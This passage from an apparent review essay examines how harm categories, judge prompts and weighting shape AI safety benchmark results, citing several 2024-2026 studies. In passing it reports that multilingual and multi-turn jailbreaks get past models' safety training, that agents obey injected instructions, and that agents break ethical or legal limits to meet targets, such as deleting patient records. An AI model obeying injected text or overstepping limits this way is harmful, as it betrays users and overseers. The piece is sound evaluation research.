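Judges also need a rule for how much harm makes a response unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They collected responses from 13 open models to each benchmark's prompts, then scored every response with all five benchmarks' methods. ForbiddenQuestions' method rated 97% of responses to that benchmark's own prompts unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as a violation. The other four methods rated 12% to 45% of the same responses unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful details.

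Overall, changing the scoring method moved the results more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread was 15.5 percentage points for scoring methods and 9.9 for prompts. The pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while some in the middle moved a long way. One model trained for finance ranged across nine of the 13 ranks.

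They also checked whether categories with the same name measure the same thing in different benchmarks. If they do, two benchmarks' rankings of the models on privacy should be more similar than, for example, one benchmark's rankings on privacy and fraud. Psychologists call these comparisons *convergent* and *discriminant* evidence. The table shows average rank correlations for four of the ten categories.

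| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

In an analysis that Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat as exploratory, a model's privacy rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its privacy rank on another. It better predicted the model's ranks for quite different harms on the same benchmark. For fraud, the match across benchmarks was the stronger one, but only narrowly. The categories were matched by name, so the privacy prompts in two benchmarks may have little in common. The result is still a good reason not to compare two "privacy" scores without reading the items. In one kind of disputed case, a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some methods penalise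 any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions.

The wording of a judge model's instructions can change the measured rate of harm even when the definition of harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge model, all with the same definition. The judge used each version to assess the same responses from six models to the 400 requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

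Most of this sensitivity came from the copyright category, where results varied by 39.6 points between versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright supplies 100 of the 400 requests, so it alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. Without a copyright category, HarmBench would look much less sensitive to wording. Harassment results did not vary at all, but the judge found almost no harmful responses there, so this stability is weak evidence that the category is well defined.

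Judges may disagree because they use different definitions of harm or because some of them are wrong. Zhang had no human labels to separate the two explanations, but Abdelnasser and colleagues had them for 1,440 responses. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on 84.7% of these responses, while another judge, PolyGuard, matched them on 59.0%. PolyGuard ranked the three Arabic models in the reverse order to Qwen3Guard, but it flagged only 6.7% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. Missed harm therefore explains its ranking better than a different definition of harm does.

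### Which failures developers fix

Developers can also use a score to decide where to focus their effort. In the invented example, halving model A's privacy rate from 12% to 6% lowers its mean by two points when privacy is one category and by three when it is split into two. Eliminating hate lowers the mean by 0.7 points before the split and 0.5 after it. A developer who wanted a better score would have more reason to work on privacy after the split, and no reason to work on a failure that has no category.

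There is less evidence for this effect than for the others, because companies seldom explain why they fixed one problem before another. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) offers one suggestive case. In an earlier study, a model from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. By 2026, developers had largely blocked attacks that used a single translated message, but attacks spread over a conversation still worked 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

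Onuoha and colleagues infer that companies fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark. That may be right, but attacks spread over a conversation may also be harder to stop, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Taxonomies can also affect training directly. ATBench used its taxonomy to generate 2,000 more agent runs and trained a small model to judge such runs. The model's accuracy at naming the failure mode rose from 3.0% to 12.3%, and at naming the source of the risk from 6.6% to 32.2%. Its accuracy also rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on a separate benchmark of real records, so it learned more than the taxonomy's vocabulary. But that benchmark only tested whether the model could tell safe runs from unsafe ones, so the result doesn't show whether the model would notice a kind of failure that the taxonomy leaves out.

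### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Benchmarks that differ so much in their categories, weights and judges might rank the same models quite differently. Li, Fung and colleagues checked this on 12 models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits to meet a performance target. The table gives unsafe rates for four of the models.

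| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They obtained 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), which is no evidence of agreement. One model lacked an AgentHarm score, so the figure covers 11 models. Ten of those scored zero on InjecAgent, so it hardly ranks them. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19 with or without InjecAgent, which doesn't suggest agreement either.

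The AgentDojo scores are puzzling, however, because the three models that failed against every attack there resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of risk. Li, Fung and colleagues say that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that the results were similar across most of AgentDojo's settings. But such agents should also fail InjecAgent, and reversed scores would be just as consistent across settings. The team calculated the AgentDojo figure by subtracting a security score from 1, so they could have reversed it by mistake, though nothing in the paper establishes that they did. Reversing the column would give a *W* of about 0.56 (*p* ≈ 0.01), which would be evidence that the rankings do agree. Somebody should check the direction of the scores before relying on the result.

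Even if every score is right, the comparison does not isolate the effect of taxonomies, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, simulated environments, scoring rules and the risks they test. A model can refuse harmful requests and still obey hidden instructions, so its rank could change between AgentHarm and AgentDojo even if both benchmarks had perfect categories. The result is a reason not to call a model safe because it did well on one benchmark.

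Measuring the effect of the categories alone would require scoring the same model outputs and changing only the category list. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that does this for harm categories. Khan and Hadfield-Menell come closest, but their scoring methods differ in judge, instructions, scale and threshold all at once. The two ways of counting "controversial" differ only in how they group labels, but those labels describe how clearly a response is unsafe, not what kind of harm it involves.

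The missing experiment would need fairly few resources. A team could take stored responses from an existing benchmark, have the same judges label them with two different category lists, and compare the rankings. Onuoha and colleagues point to several existing Swahili datasets that apply different labels to an overlapping pool of tweets. Different people did the labelling, though, so comparing these datasets would mix the effect of the list with that of the coders.

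### Ten lists of harm in three languages

Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 datasets used for AI safety in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found at least ten schemes for labelling harm that do not match one another. One has three levels of hate, another labels texts only as offensive or not, and a third has 12 kinds of hazard. To compare the languages, they mapped every scheme to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

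They then counted the categories in which each language had material originally written in it rather than translated. French and Swahili had four each and Hausa had two. Hausa had no self-harm material, translated or not. People often refer to self-harm and sex indirectly, and a translated English prompt may not contain the expressions a Hausa speaker would use.

Some of these counts depend on how Onuoha and colleagues defined their categories. They define extremism as ideological or communal violence, so one Hausa resource's prompts about violence against particular individuals count towards none of the six categories. A general violence category would have raised Hausa's total to three. Another Hausa dataset has a single label for offensive text, which the team counted under both hate speech and harassment. A Swahili test of whether agents commit fraud or leak private information falls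 outside all six categories, although a national AI safety institute contributed it and native speakers reviewed it.

They kept each dataset's original labels beside their own, so anyone who disagrees with a mapping can redo it. But a single annotator assessed each dataset's material in each language, and they give no measure of how often a second person would have mapped it the same way.

Many translated datasets inherit their categories, along with their prompts, from English. For SalamahBench, Abdelnasser and colleagues also adopted an existing list, the 12 MLCommons hazard categories, but they left out "specialized advice" because advice in that category may be safe if it tells the user to consult a professional, and automated judges cannot reliably check for this. The benchmark therefore lacks the category that covers bad medical advice and, in MLCommons's version 1.0, elections.

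In Abdelnasser and colleagues' evaluation, harmful requests that fit none of the other 11 categories go into "Others". Ten of the 14 categories in X-Safety, one of the source datasets, ended up there. Abdelnasser and colleagues report results for "Others" separately and include them in the overall unsafe rate, but not in the equal-weight average. A model could therefore become much more dangerous on these requests without any change in that average.

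Two of the three judges, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, also sort harms by the MLCommons list. Any harm missing from that list is therefore missing from both the benchmark's categories and the judge's, so comparing the two will not reveal the gap.

### Whether a general list can capture harm

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that better mapping would not solve the problem. In their view, harm comes from using a system in a particular social setting, so any list written for a technology in general will be incomplete. Such lists are also weighted towards harms that a developer can test for in the laboratory.

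Berman and colleagues also argue that some harms can't be measured on a common scale. Language models tend to work badly in Indigenous languages, and collecting more data in those languages is one way to improve them. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data than about having access to the technology. If a benchmark lists poor performance in Māori as a harm, a developer could improve the score by gathering data that a community wants to protect. Berman and colleagues say the community should decide between these concerns, because the developer is poorly placed to weigh them.

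Whoever writes a taxonomy has power over which concerns count, and that power grows when the taxonomy becomes a standard. Berman and colleagues therefore want affected communities to have a say in how organisations use and monitor AI systems before anyone relies on general evaluations. They leave the practical details for later and accept that taxonomies can be useful inputs to this process.

People usually defend shared category lists by arguing that nobody can compare systems without them. Li, Fung and colleagues call for standard risk categories and a common set of eight to ten agent benchmarks, because nobody can now rank models across different risks without rerunning the tests. The MLCommons list allowed Abdelnasser and colleagues to combine requests from nine datasets with incompatible labels and to follow one category across six varieties of Arabic. Shared lists can also help the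 communities that Berman and colleagues worry about. For example, Onuoha and colleagues could show that Hausa has no self-harm material only because they compared it with other languages using the same six categories.

A shared list of categories is not enough for a fair comparison, though. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied all took their categories from company policies, but their results differed on which models were worst on privacy. Developers would also need to use the same definitions, test items and scoring rules.

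Berman and colleagues argue most persuasively against averages. Adding a privacy rate to a hate rate assumes that one point of each is equally bad, and no choice of categories can justify that assumption for everyone. Their argument is weaker against narrow tests of specific failures. An agent that deletes 412 patient records when asked to merge them has failed in any clinic. Community-led monitoring would also need categories, because someone has to decide which complaints are about the same problem.

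Benchmark makers could answer much of the objection by publishing the rate for each category and letting users choose the weights. A clinic could then give privacy half of the total weight, and a Māori organisation could leave out language performance or add a category of its own. Splitting one category would no longer determine which model looks safer, though the results would still miss any harm that nobody had listed or tested.
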